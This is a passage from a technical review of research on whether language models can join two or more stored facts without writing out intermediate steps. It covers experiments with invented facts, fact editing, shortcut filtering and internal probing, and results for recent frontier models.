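The models recalled the single facts but had 0% accuracy when answering two-hop questions directly. Balesni and colleagues also found that the models gave the right answer no higher probability than randomly shuffled answers, so the models had not even learned to prefer the right answer.

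The researchers tried two repairs. One was the forced storage order described earlier, with the first fact of each chain in lower layers than the second. The other was a training reward for producing the bridge entity inside the model's layers. One version of this reward used the logit lens to raise the score of the bridge's token, and another pushed the vector towards that token's embedding. Neither repair raised accuracy on direct answers. The rewarded models learned to produce the bridge for the training questions, but on test questions the match stayed close to chance.

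The training set also put little pressure on the models to learn to join facts. Each bridge entity appeared in exactly two atomic facts and one two-hop example. Counting stored items as for the invented graph, a model that memorises and a model that joins facts both need three items per chain. The first stores the two facts and the two-hop answer, and the second stores the two facts and a second copy of the one used as the second hop. Balesni and colleagues name this fixed ratio as a possible cause of the failure, though they doubt that ordinary pretraining text is any more favourable to joining.

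### Facts that share a document or a prompt

Accuracy with the same kind of invented facts was above chance when both facts of a chain always appeared in the same training document, in logical order. Llama 3 8B also answered some two-hop questions directly when the prompt contained the facts mixed in with ten unrelated chains.

If both facts appear in the same document, a model's success is weak evidence that it joins them. When "Showing" follows "Russ" in that document, the model can learn to associate them directly, without looking up Hay. Balesni and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves. Tests that supply the facts in the prompt don't measure stored knowledge.

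They also put other text between the two facts, since real documents rarely state them back to back. Details about the couple, such as their heights, made little difference. Facts about three other chains lowered accuracy, and facts about ten reduced it to chance. Even then, the right answer was more probable than a random one, so some association remained.

### One invented fact and one natural fact

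The researchers then combined invented facts with facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining. They built 17 datasets of about 20 facts each, which linked fictional people to real things. One fact was that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. The model had already learned something about Scala, so they could ask it when Nadia's favourite language was released or who created it.

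| Question type | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| The invented fact alone | Over 99% |
| The natural fact alone | About 65% |
| Both joined, answered directly | About 20% |

No text had stated the release year of Nadia's favourite language, so the model must have joined the two facts. It did so unreliably, succeeding on only about three in ten questions whose natural fact it knew, even if all its correct two-hop answers came from those questions. Accuracy also varied widely with the type of bridge and answer.

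This experiment changed the paper's conclusion. The first version, *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), claimed in its subtitle that language models trained on A→B and B→C fail to learn A→C. The revised 2025 version describes language models as "undeniably capable" of latent two-hop reasoning. The original result still stands, but only for two invented facts learned in separate documents.

### Where a new fact has to be stored

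Balesni and colleagues took the idea of mixing invented and natural facts from Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*. These researchers tested a new fact in either position of a chain, using OLMo-7b, an open model with 32 layers:

- New fact first: the model learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo, and has to say which language people speak in John Doe's city.
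- New fact second: it learns that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe, and has to name the mayor of the city that contains Sensō-ji temple.

The reported score is the average position of the right answer when the possible answers are ranked by the probability the model gave them. A score of 0 means that the right answer always came first. This is more lenient than accuracy, because a model gets credit for placing the right answer second.

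To find where the model stores a new fact, they looked for three kinds of component, where a component is an MLP or attention head at a given layer and position. Informative components hold the new fact as a change in their weights. Upstream components turn the question into the right query for them, and downstream components turn what they return into the final answer. The test for an informative component C is

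informative score = R(original model with C's fine-tuned weights) − R(original model)

where R measures how strongly the model favours the right answer. A high score means that the changed weights of that one component are enough to move the model towards the new conclusion.

New facts used as the first hop had their informative components mostly in the early and middle MLPs, at the tokens of the person's name. New facts used as the second hop had them in the late layers, at the last token. Feng and colleagues then checked this by freezing some layers during fine-tuning, so that the model had to store the new facts in the others:

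| Layers frozen | New fact alone | Conclusion, new fact first | Conclusion, new fact second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no learning) | 9.10–9.20 | 9.25 | 9.50 |

A model can therefore recall a fact perfectly from either group of layers but use it in only one position of a reasoning chain. Recall tests do not detect this limitation. The pattern matches the two-zone circuit in the small transformers.

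OLMo did better than Ye and colleagues' small transformers in one respect, though. It used facts stated only on their own as second hops fairly well, while the small transformers never did. A plausible reason is that pretrained models also look up facts late in the network when they answer single-fact questions. *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, which copies selected weights from a fine-tuned model into the original one, found two pathways for recalling facts. The model can gather information about an entity while it reads the name, or retrieve the fact at the last token, just before answering. If fine-tuning changes the weights on both pathways, it stores the fact in both places without any two-hop examples.

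The results depend on how the model is fine-tuned. Feng and colleagues often found that the model drew conclusions only at certain learning rates, and they report the rates that worked most reliably.

### How pretraining could teach a model to use new facts

Feng and colleagues call the upstream and downstream components extractive structures, and propose that models learn them when they are trained on a consequence of a fact already stored in their weights. Suppose a model has learned that someone lives in Tokyo and is then trained on a sentence implying that this person speaks Japanese. It can reduce its error by memorising the sentence or by retrieving the stored city and using it. The second option strengthens components that can read facts in the form training stores them. If the consequence comes before the fact in training, the model has no stored city to retrieve and can only memorise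 the sentence.

They tested this with a made-up kind of consequence. They assigned each city a random animal, such as a tiger for Tokyo, and used two nonsense verbs for the relations, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained a model on such facts and their consequences in three orders, then fine-tuned it on "dax" facts about new people and asked for the matching "wug" statements. The model did much better if it had seen the facts first, or facts and consequences mixed together, than if it had seen all the consequences first. It learned the training sentences equally well in all three orders. The model that saw the consequences first still drew a few correct conclusions, which the hypothesis doesn't explain.

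A further experiment moved the learned ability from one model to another:

1. Train a model on the facts, then on their consequences, and record how the weights change in the second stage.
2. Train a fresh copy of the original model on different facts, which assign the same people to other cities.
3. Add the recorded change to this copy, and ask for the consequences of its own facts.

The right answer's average position improved from 9.13 to 1.13, compared with 8.38 when the weight change came from training on the consequences alone. The recorded change must therefore contain a way of using facts. It also contained some memorised conclusions, because the copy gave the original consequences an average position of 3.30. This is good evidence that training can produce such structures, and the order effect also appeared in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. Ordinary pretraining may produce these structures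 in the same way, but that is an inference, since nobody controlled the order of the original training text.

### Why two invented facts still fail

If a model can use a new fact in either position, it is puzzling that it can't join two new facts. The experiments give this picture:

| First fact | Second fact | Bridge entity | Direct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented | Natural | Real | About 20% correct (Balesni and colleagues), 0.00 average position (Feng and colleagues) |
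| Natural | Invented | Real | 1.80 average position (Feng and colleagues) |
| Invented | Invented | Invented | 0% correct (Balesni and colleagues) |

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model fails to combine the facts because the bridge entity's output and input forms differ. The model learns Hay as an output from one fact and as an input from the other, and nothing in the training text requires the two forms to match. Tokyo and Scala appeared in both roles many times during pretraining, so the model has probably already linked their two forms. Fu and colleagues removed the same obstacle in their loop by moving the bridge vector towards the entity's input vector.

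Another possible explanation is that invented facts are not stored in a way that lets them serve as second hops. Natural facts, unlike invented ones, have probably served as second hops somewhere in the pretraining text. This would explain why the model succeeds on Nadia's programming language, but not why it succeeds on the mayor of Tokyo, where the new fact came second. The form of the bridge therefore explains the three rows better, although the experiments also differ in other ways. Balesni and colleagues checked some of these differences in preliminary runs and found that the learning rate, the number of passes and the use of paraphrases did not explain the gap. They say they cannot explain why one natural fact makes such a difference.

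A direct test would be to fine-tune a model on two new facts that share a real entity. For example, the model could learn that John Doe lives in Tokyo and that Tokyo's new mayor is Jane Roe, and then be asked to name the mayor of John Doe's city. If the form of the bridge entity is the obstacle, the model should do about as well on this question as on other chains through Tokyo.

Some natural facts support new learning better than others. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) took relations that a model already knew, such as the continent of a place, and gave each answer a random new label, such as "crab" for Europe. They fine-tuned the model on the labels of some places, including "crab" for Paris, and tested it on others, such as Munich. The fine-tuning text never mentioned the continents or explained the rule, so the model had to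 use its stored knowledge that Munich is in Europe to label it correctly.

Across 11 models and 70 relations, success on the new places depended strongly on whether, before fine-tuning, a linear probe could read the original answer from the model's vector for the place. The correlation was 0.87 to 0.92 within each model, and still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for how well the model recalled the original facts, how many subjects and answers there were, and how often the subjects appear in pretraining text. Even when a model can recall a fact, it often can't use it for the new relation if a probe can't read it easily.

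The model's mistakes are also consistent with this. When it gave the wrong label, such as the label for Asia to Munich, the wrong answer was usually among the probe's top answers. It appeared there more often than among the model's own answers before fine-tuning. This is a correlation, because the researchers didn't test the effect of changing how readable a fact was, but it may partly explain the large differences between types of question behind the 20% average.

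### Facts in separate adapters

Companies sometimes keep new knowledge in separate add-ons, for instance because privacy rules prevent them from pooling the data. Each LoRA fine-tuning run produces a set of added matrices, called an adapter, which others can load and combine with other adapters. In *Position*, Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) argue that combining adapters doesn't combine the facts in them.

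They prove this for a one-layer model in which an adapter changes a single fact. Let φ be the vector of MLP activations for a one-hop prompt, such as "the spouse of Zint". The smallest update that changes the answer is

change in weights = (new answer − old answer) × φᵀ / |φ|²

For another prompt with activations ψ, this update adds (new answer − old answer), multiplied by (φ · ψ) / |φ|². The adapter therefore affects other prompts in proportion to their resemblance to its training prompt. Suppose one adapter stores that Zint's spouse is Frosk and another stores that Frosk lives in Narik. The prompt "the home of the spouse of Zint" resembles both training prompts a little, so the adapters together add a blend of "Frosk" and "Narik". Adding the updates does not first identify Frosk as Zint's spouse and then look up Frosk's home.

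The theorem alone is weak evidence about large models, because a single layer can't do two lookups in a row whether or not the facts sit in separate adapters. The experiments are more informative. Chen and colleagues trained one adapter on who is married to whom and another on where the spouses live, for models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. They combined the adapters by averaging them or by selecting adapters for each token. In the main comparison, a 14-billion-parameter model stayed below 10% accuracy on where someone's spouse lives, even when the prompt asked for written steps. Performance was poor at every model size and for familiar names. Adding a third adapter trained directly on the two-hop relation helped larger models, but that adapter already held the kind of answer the question required.

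### Whether conclusions follow an edited fact

Model editing is only useful if the conclusions that depend on a changed fact change with it. RippleEdits, a benchmark for such consequences, tests the edited fact in both positions of a chain. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates this with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling:

- Edited fact first: the profession of Prince's sibling should become the profession of the new person.
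- Edited fact second: the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records should also change, because Prince founded the label.

Feng and colleagues' results predict that the layers an edit changes determine which of these conclusions the model draws. An edit confined to early and middle layers should update the sibling's profession but not the answer about Paisley Park Records, and an edit confined to late layers should do the reverse. Several well-known editing methods look for the place where a model stores a fact and change only that place, but Feng and colleagues recommend editing the fact at every layer.

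Recent editing results are compatible with weak propagation, but the evidence is thin. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied RippleEdits to LLaDA and Dream, two models that generate text by filling in hidden words. The evaluation used 100 single edits about popular entities and included tests of whether facts that follow logically from an edit also changed. Among edits that succeeded under both versions of the editing method, LLaDA scored 0.33 on these tests and Dream 0.50. These scores suggest that a successful edit often fails to change the facts that follow from it, but they come from only nine edits for LLaDA and eight for Dream, too few to estimate how often this happens.

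*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports progress on longer chains with JNO, a method that changes a fact together with related facts. On 200 cases from the MQuAKE benchmark, using Llama 3 8B, JNO beat the strongest earlier method by a relative 6.3% on two-hop questions, 9.4% on three-hop and 15.8% on four-hop. The test is easier than real use in two ways. The editing method receives all the changes along the chain, so it doesn't have to work out which facts belong together. The score also only checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the updated answer than to the old one, so a model can pass while still giving a third answer.

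Balesni and colleagues' result with Nadia's programming language suggests roughly what to expect when a model answers directly. If a changed fact leads to a familiar entity, the model will sometimes correctly answer questions that depend on that fact, but a developer can't rely on this for any particular question. The model is likely to do worse when a question combines two changed facts linked by an entity it barely knows.

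### Why writing the steps out works

Balesni and colleagues' models scored 0% on two-hop questions about invented facts when they answered directly, but they answered the same questions with high accuracy when they wrote out the intermediate step in a chain of thought. The weights therefore already contained the facts in a form the models could use.

In the running example, once a model has written "The singer of 'Superstition' is Stevie Wonder. His mother is", the bridge is part of its input. The next prediction starts again at the first layer, with Stevie Wonder's own input vector, and requires only the fact (Stevie Wonder, mother, Lula), which the model learned to look up from a plain statement. This lookup requires no second copy of the fact in the upper layers, as Johnston and colleagues' storage measurements also suggest. It also requires no extra depth and no match between the output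 and input forms of the bridge.

Models may still have to learn to write out the reasoning steps. When Balesni and colleagues removed the worked examples from the training set, Llama 3 8B recalled the single facts as well as before, but its accuracy with written steps fell sharply. Chen and colleagues trained their separate adapters only on the individual relations, and these adapters failed even when the prompt asked for written steps. Chen and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning data needs to contain reasoning in a format close to that of the test.

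*Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (Yin and Wang, 2025) separates knowing the facts from knowing which step to write next. The facts form a graph of letters with number values, in which each link adds or subtracts a fixed amount. For example, if B is always A plus 1, then A=100 gives B=101. The training texts contained only short pieces of each chain, mixed with unrelated letters and random numbers. In the test, the model had to write out complete chains of 5, 10 or 15 letters step by step.

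When given a correct start to the chain, a small three-layer transformer reliably computed the next letter's value, although it had never seen a chain that long. Without examples in the prompt, it almost never wrote the right letters in the right order. One worked example, which showed the order but used different numbers, sharply raised its accuracy on whole chains. More examples did not clearly improve it further.

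Yin and Wang traced this to two mechanisms. Some attention heads copy the order of the letters from the example, and others attend only to the letter on which the next value depends. Models needed at least two layers with two attention heads each. Performance also rose markedly once the pieces reached about 0.3 of the full chain's length, or three letters for a chain of ten. A question such as "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?" is easier in this respect because its wording already gives the order of the lookups.

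### Feeding the bridge back without lengthening the text

If chain of thought works because the bridge re-enters at the bottom of the network, a model shouldn't have to add the steps to its text. Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, tested a design that does this while the model is still reading the question:

1. The model reads the question in small groups of tokens.
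2. After each group, a small added module reads the vectors from a late layer and writes a short thought in words, if there is anything to conclude yet.
3. A second module compresses the thought into vectors of a fixed size.
4. The model adds these vectors to the next group of tokens just after its first layer.

So the thought passes through almost the whole network again, as a written step would, but it never appears in the text. During training, the researchers supplied the correct thought as early as the question allowed.

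One study fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on two-hop questions. In one version, the fine-tuning data contained the required facts. In the other, the data included only questions that matched what the model already knew. The study also tested two earlier methods, Coconut and iCoT. Coconut feeds the model's own vectors back as extra inputs instead of words, and iCoT gradually removes the written steps during training.

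| Method | Facts in the fine-tuning data | Facts the model already knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer | 33.5% | 31.9% |
| Written steps | 54.8% | 43.1% |
| Thinking States | 54.9% | 43.1% |
| Coconut | 33.7% | 32.6% |
| iCoT | 28.8% | 36.3% |

Thinking States matched written steps in both versions and ran about 1.2 times as fast. The result supports the explanation of why chain of thought works, and it is consistent with the finding that looped models did best when the bridge came back as a token's input vector. Coconut also returns information to the bottom of the network, but it did no better than direct answers. This could be because its thoughts aren't words or because its training doesn't show it the correct bridge at each point.

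Even with written steps, the model got fewer than half of the questions right in the version built from facts it already knew. Writing out the bridge entity gives the second lookup a normal input, but the model still has to retrieve both facts correctly. If it gets the bridge wrong, the second lookup uses the wrong entity.

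## Real-world facts in pretrained models and the problem of shortcuts

Large public models learned about real people and places from text that outsiders mostly can't inspect, so a correct answer to a two-hop question may not come from combining two facts. Since 2024, researchers have made their tests stricter to account for this.

### Two ways to be right without joining facts

Suppose someone asks a model which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984, the Games took place in Los Angeles, and the answer is the United States. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) use this question in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* to illustrate two shortcuts:

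- Johansson is American, so her name and "United States" appear together in many documents. A model that has learned this association can answer without retrieving any year.
- "United States" is a frequent answer to questions about countries. A model can guess it without using Johansson's name at all.

Asking the model the two single-hop questions doesn't show which route it took, because it may know both facts and still use a shortcut. The compositionality gap relies on this check. Yang and colleagues took the 8,693 celebrity questions that Press and colleagues had used to measure the gap and searched Dolma, an open training corpus, for documents that mention both the celebrity and the answer. They found at least one such document for 85% of the questions, and for 100% of some types, such as the capital of a celebrity's home country. This doesn't prove that any model used a shortcut, but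 it means the true gap may be wider than the measured one.

Shortcuts also cause problems when developers edit a model. *Opening the Black Box*, a 2026 survey, reports that Ju and colleagues traced failed edits to neurons that link the first entity of a chain directly to the last, a link that remains when someone edits a fact in the middle.

### Looking for the two hops inside the model

In an earlier study from February 2024, Yang and colleagues looked for signs of each hop inside the model, without considering whether its answer was right. Their dataset, TwoHopFact, has 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, and they tested Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

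For the first hop, they took prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" and applied the logit lens to the vector at the end of the song's title to get a probability for the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They then changed the song to "Thriller", or changed "the singer of 'Superstition'" to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'", and checked whether the original prompt gave that token a higher probability. Changing the relation is the more informative control because the title stays in the prompt, so a model that merely associates the title with Stevie Wonder should give the token a similar probability in both versions.

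For the second hop, they tested whether the model uses the bridge. If it does, a stronger trace of Stevie Wonder should make its output more like its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They moved the vector in the direction that raises the bridge's probability fastest:

new vector = vector + α × gradient of the bridge's log probability

They then checked whether the two outputs became more alike as α rose from zero. Because they compared whole probability distributions, the test works even if the model doesn't know who the mother is.

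| Share of prompts with the expected effect | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First hop, compared with another song | 71% | 72% | 78% | 50% |
| First hop, compared with another relation | 63% | 64% | 76% | 50% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% | 50% |

Evidence for the first hop became clearer with model size, but evidence for the second did not. Both effects occurred together in up to 46% of prompts for the smallest model, where chance would give 25%. This is moderate evidence at best, because the figures are for the best layer in each model and the tests measure only the direction of a change, so a tiny effect counts as much as a large one. The researchers also note that a model may use other pathways that their tests miss.

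Some types of question gave much stronger results. In up to 12 of the 52 types, both effects occurred together in more than 64% of prompts, which is the share expected if each occurs independently in 80% of prompts. Among the most consistent types were two in which the bridge entity is a country: questions about the president of the country with a given anthem, and questions about the anthem of the country with a given capital.

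### SOCRATES and its filters

TwoHopFact didn't rule out shortcuts. In late 2024, Yang and colleagues went back to scoring answers, with a dataset called SOCRATES (short for "shortcut-free latent reasoning"). They built and filtered it in several steps:

1. They chose pairs of well-known facts whose combination rarely comes up in text, such as a person's birth year and a Nobel laureate of that year. They dropped questions in which another simple fact links the two ends. The Johansson question fails here, because she was also born in the United States.
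2. They dropped questions whose bridge is easy to guess from a name, such as the country of the University of Washington. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to guess the country from the name alone, and discarded the question if either succeeded. Natalie Portman, who was born in Israel, is the kind of case that remained.
3. They searched about 4.8 billion documents from public training corpora and discarded a question if the head entity and the answer ever appeared in the same document, under any of their names.
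4. For each model, they removed right answers that the model could have guessed. One model correctly named Albert Einstein as the physics laureate from the birth year of Turid Balke, 1921. It also named Einstein when the prompt said only "In the year, the Nobel Prize in Physics was awarded to", so the answer didn't count.
5. They removed answers in which the model wrote out the bridge first or listed several candidates.

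The search in step 3 cut about 100,000 questions to about 32,000. The researchers then removed some of the questions that used years as bridges, leaving 7,232 questions of 17 types. A question about Ryan Cayabyab, a composer born in 1954, passed every filter. The model named Linus Pauling as the chemistry laureate of Cayabyab's birth year, but named Richard Kuhn when the prompt left out the year.

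The score is the share of these cleaner questions that a model gets right when it knows both single facts, which is one minus the compositionality gap on those questions. It is probably slightly too low, because step 4 discards only right answers, including some that the model may have worked out properly.

### Countries and years

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models. The two best, both commercial models of 2024, did very well with countries as bridges and very badly with years:

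| Bridge entity | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The overall score is low mainly because years are the bridge in 6,975 of the 7,232 questions and countries in only 166. If most of the questions had been about countries, the same models would have appeared to combine facts well. The country scores are based on few questions, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

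With written steps, GPT-4o scored 92.8% overall, and models did about as well with years as with countries. The models therefore had the facts but failed on years when they had to combine them without writing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 6.1% when Yang and colleagues told it to think step by step internally and to use the person's birth year, so the hint did not replace writing out the bridge. In 96% of the cases where the model wrote out its steps and still failed, it had named the wrong bridge.

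Without the filters, the models' average score on questions of the same types was about three times as high. To check whether shortcuts still affected the country scores, the researchers discarded every question whose head entity and answer appeared together in a Google search. The scores of the five models with enough questions left fell by an average of only 3% in relative terms.

The strongest check used OLMo 7B, an open model whose training text is available in full and in order. For 110 two-hop questions, the model learned both single facts, could not guess the answer, and never saw the head entity and the answer in the same training sequence. It answered 13 of these questions correctly at some point during training, 12 of them only after learning both facts. One asked for the national anthem of the country where a particular Philippine university is located. The cases are few, but they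 show that ordinary pretraining can teach a model to combine facts that no training sequence had combined.

Yang and colleagues suggest that models combine facts through countries because training text often does so, though they call this an untested hypothesis. It is consistent with the experiments on invented graphs, where models could use a fact as the second hop only if it had appeared as a second hop in training. SOCRATES excludes text that connects a particular university to the Philippine anthem, but not text that connects another person or place in the Philippines to the anthem. Its questions are therefore closer to in-distribution than out-of-distribution. Training text probably connects descriptions like "the year she was born" to a list of Nobel laureates much less often than it combines facts about countries.

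The first hop also differs by type of bridge. Yang and colleagues examined Mistral 7B with Patchscopes, a method that copies a vector from one prompt into another so that the model's output describes what the vector encodes. They recovered the bridge from the vector at the end of the description more often when it was a country than when it was a year, even though the model could recall both single facts in each case.

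### A bridge that arrives too late

Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes in 2024 to find where in a model each hop takes place. They built 82,020 two-hop prompts, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and removed those a model could answer without the song or without the relation. In Llama and Pythia models, they copied vectors into a prompt that lists well-known names with short descriptions, so that the model would describe whatever entity the vector held.

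John Lennon typically became readable in the early layers, at the word "Imagine". Yoko Ono became readable later, at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the first step happened on average at layer 8 and the second at layer 17. The order matches the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in their small transformer.

Biran and colleagues then compared prompts the model answered correctly with prompts it got wrong despite knowing both facts. They propose that the model sometimes finds the bridge so late that the remaining layers no longer hold the second fact. To test this, they used a method they call back-patching:

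1. Run the prompt and record the vector at one position after a late layer.
2. Run the same prompt again, but insert that vector at the same position in an earlier layer.
3. Let the model continue from there.

The model thus gets to use its earlier layers a second time, much like a looped transformer, without any change to its weights. The researchers tried this at the end of the first hop and at the end of the prompt:

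| Model | Layer where the bridge appears, right answers | Layer where the bridge appears, wrong answers | Wrong answers that back-patching could repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41–42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32–36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39–47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57–58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 | 4.9 | 56–66% |
| Pythia 12B | 5.0 | 6.3 | 62–63% |

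Biran and colleagues counted a failure as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a model with 32 layers has 496 pairs. Some repairs may be luck, so the repair rates should be read as overestimates. The researchers don't propose back-patching as a practical method, because nobody knows in advance which pair to use.

Lateness alone also doesn't fit the results in the table. The bridge appeared clearly later for wrong answers in three of the six models, and slightly earlier in two. One of those two, Pythia 6.9B, had the highest repair rate. A second pass through the early layers could also help, regardless of when the bridge appears, because those layers store facts that the later ones lack. The experiments on small transformers point to that cause.

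*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) gives more direct evidence that timing matters. The researchers asked two Qwen models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, two-hop questions about real facts and inserted each model's own vector for the correct bridge at different layers. Inserting it in the early to middle layers raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26%, not far below the 22–34% that the models reached when the question named the bridge. Inserting it in late layers had no such effect. The second hop starts reading the bridge in the middle layers, so a bridge that forms after that is too late to be used.

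Interventions like this can also expose a shortcut. *MicroLens* (2026) describes a test of Gemma 3 4B on prompts such as one asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Dallas and Austin certainly appear together in many documents, so a correct answer alone doesn't show that the model first identified the state. But when the researchers replaced the internal "Texas" with "California", the model answered "Sacramento". If it had relied on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, it would still have answered "Austin". In 92% of the 25 American questions that the model got right, the state also became readable before the capital.

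### Answers that appear before the bridge

The picture of one hop after another rests mostly on two-hop questions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B on chains of up to four real facts, again with Patchscopes. They recorded the earliest layer at which each entity became readable, among questions where the model got the whole chain and every single fact right:

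| Hops | Llama 3: first bridge | Llama 3: final answer | GPT-J: first bridge | GPT-J: final answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 9.5 |

The bridge columns refer to the last word of the subject and the answer columns to the last word of the question. In Llama 3, the final answer to a four-hop question was readable before the first bridge, which could not happen if the model strictly worked through the chain. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion and report that it becomes more common as chains get longer. They found none on two-hop questions, so the result doesn't contradict Biran and colleagues on the questions they studied. In GPT-J, the answer never became readable before the first bridge on average, though on four-hop questions it became readable slightly earlier than the last bridge did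 at the same position.

In their explanation, early layers recall many entities that the words of the question make likely, including some from late in the chain, and attention in deeper layers then picks out the answer. On this view, a neat sequence of hops is only the most probable pattern, and a shortcut occurs when the early guess decides the answer. To test whether early recall matters, they replaced single activations with corrupted ones and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, early activations at the last few words mattered more than those at the subject, and the difference grew with longer chains. In the stronger Llama 3, those at the subject mattered more.

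An early answer may reflect the choice of questions more than the model's reasoning. Liu and colleagues kept every question for which the model got both the answer and the single facts right, so their set may include answers that the model could guess from the last few words. If a long question ends by asking for a country, a popular country may be readable almost at once. Patchscopes output from early layers is also noisy, as the researchers acknowledge, although the inversion in Llama 3 remained after they filtered that output. Repeating the experiment on questions filtered like those in SOCRATES would show how much of the inversion comes from shortcuts.

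### Two hops with nothing to memorise

Filtering real questions can't fully rule out shortcuts when the training text is secret. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.2, avoided this problem by testing pretrained models on random facts given in the prompt. The test therefore doesn't measure knowledge stored in the weights. It tests only whether models can join facts, which is the second claim in the parametric-knowledge assumption.

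The prompt gives three people's birth years, as in "Ann was born in 1987". It then pairs each person with a new one, as in "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and ends with "Bob was born in the year of". To answer immediately, the model has to find Ann and then her year. Names and years are random, so no association from training helps, and guessing among the three years is right 33.3% of the time.

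Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters, on one or two trillion tokens of filtered web text. Some were transformers and others were linear models, which replace attention with a memory of fixed size. The table gives the results for models trained on a trillion tokens, with 1,000 questions per test and the best learning rate for each design:

| Test | Result | Chance |
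| --- | --- | --- |
| One hop: repeat a year stated in the prompt | 99.1–100% for every design and size | 20% |
| Two hops, transformers with 8 billion parameters | About 50% | 33.3% |
| Two hops, all other models | Within 5 points of chance | 33.3% |

If a model solves some questions and guesses among the three years on the rest, a score of 50% means that it solves about a quarter of them:

p + (1 − p) / 3 = 0.5, so p = 0.25

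The transformers lost most of their advantage over guessing when Allen-Zhu spread 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text between the statements. They still got at least 99.5% of the one-hop questions right with that much text, so the difficulty was in the extra hop. Other wordings, worked examples in the prompt and facts other than birth years made no notable difference.

The result is strong evidence that general web text teaches this skill slowly, but weak evidence about larger models. Only the largest transformers rose above chance, which suggests the skill was beginning to emerge at that size, and Allen-Zhu expects larger models may well learn it. Three sizes are too few to predict how fast the skill would improve with size, and the result puts no upper limit on how well the much larger commercial models of 2025 and 2026 could do. Allen-Zhu also tested the models straight after pretraining,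 before the further training that commercial models receive.

Training on more text may help even without more parameters. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* reports that Llama 3 8B, which is the same size but was trained on far more tokens, answered some two-hop questions about invented facts in its prompt. However, the two tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Allen-Zhu recommends adding simple two-hop examples to the training text well before the first trillion tokens. All 64 models were trained on the same kind of web text, so the runs don't test that advice.

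## Frontier models answering without written steps

In 2024, GPT-4o correctly answered only 5.7% of the SOCRATES questions that used a year as the bridge, even though it knew both facts. Commercial models have since become much better at chaining real facts without writing anything down. Greenblatt tested them on a new set of questions in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-hop questions right, while the older GPT-4 got 9.7%.

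### Chains that run through numbers

Each chain in Greenblatt's dataset begins with a whole number, such as an element's atomic number, the age at which someone died or the number of seats a state has in the US House of Representatives. The number then leads to something else:

- the element with that atomic number
- the state that was number X to join the United States
- the winner of a Nobel Prize, an Oscar or the Miss America contest in the year 1900 plus X

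Some chains continue from the state to its motto, flower or number of counties, or from a prize winner to their year or day of birth. Worked out by hand, three of the chains look like this:

| Hops | Start of the chain | Steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | The age at which Nikola Tesla died | 86 → radon |
| 3 | The age at which Alexander Pushkin died | 37 → Nebraska → its state flower |
| 4 | The atomic number of manganese | 25 → Arkansas → 75 counties → Miss America 1975 |

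Almost any two kinds of fact can be linked by a number, so a text is unlikely to have mentioned Tesla's death together with radon. Greenblatt also chose question types with many possible answers. Always giving the most common answer scores below 5%, as does always guessing the most common intermediate value. The dataset leaves out steps that a model can skip because the wording is too familiar. For instance, "the 17th US president" is such a common way to introduce Andrew Johnson that a question about that president's birthday hardly needs two hops.

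Greenblatt asked each question on its own and also with filler, here the numbers from 1 to 300 written out after the question:

| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

On three hops, GPT-4 got 3.9%, no better than guessing, and Claude Opus 4 got 7%, barely better than guessing. Every model was at or near chance on four hops. Newer models did not always do better: Opus 4 beat its successor, Opus 4.5.

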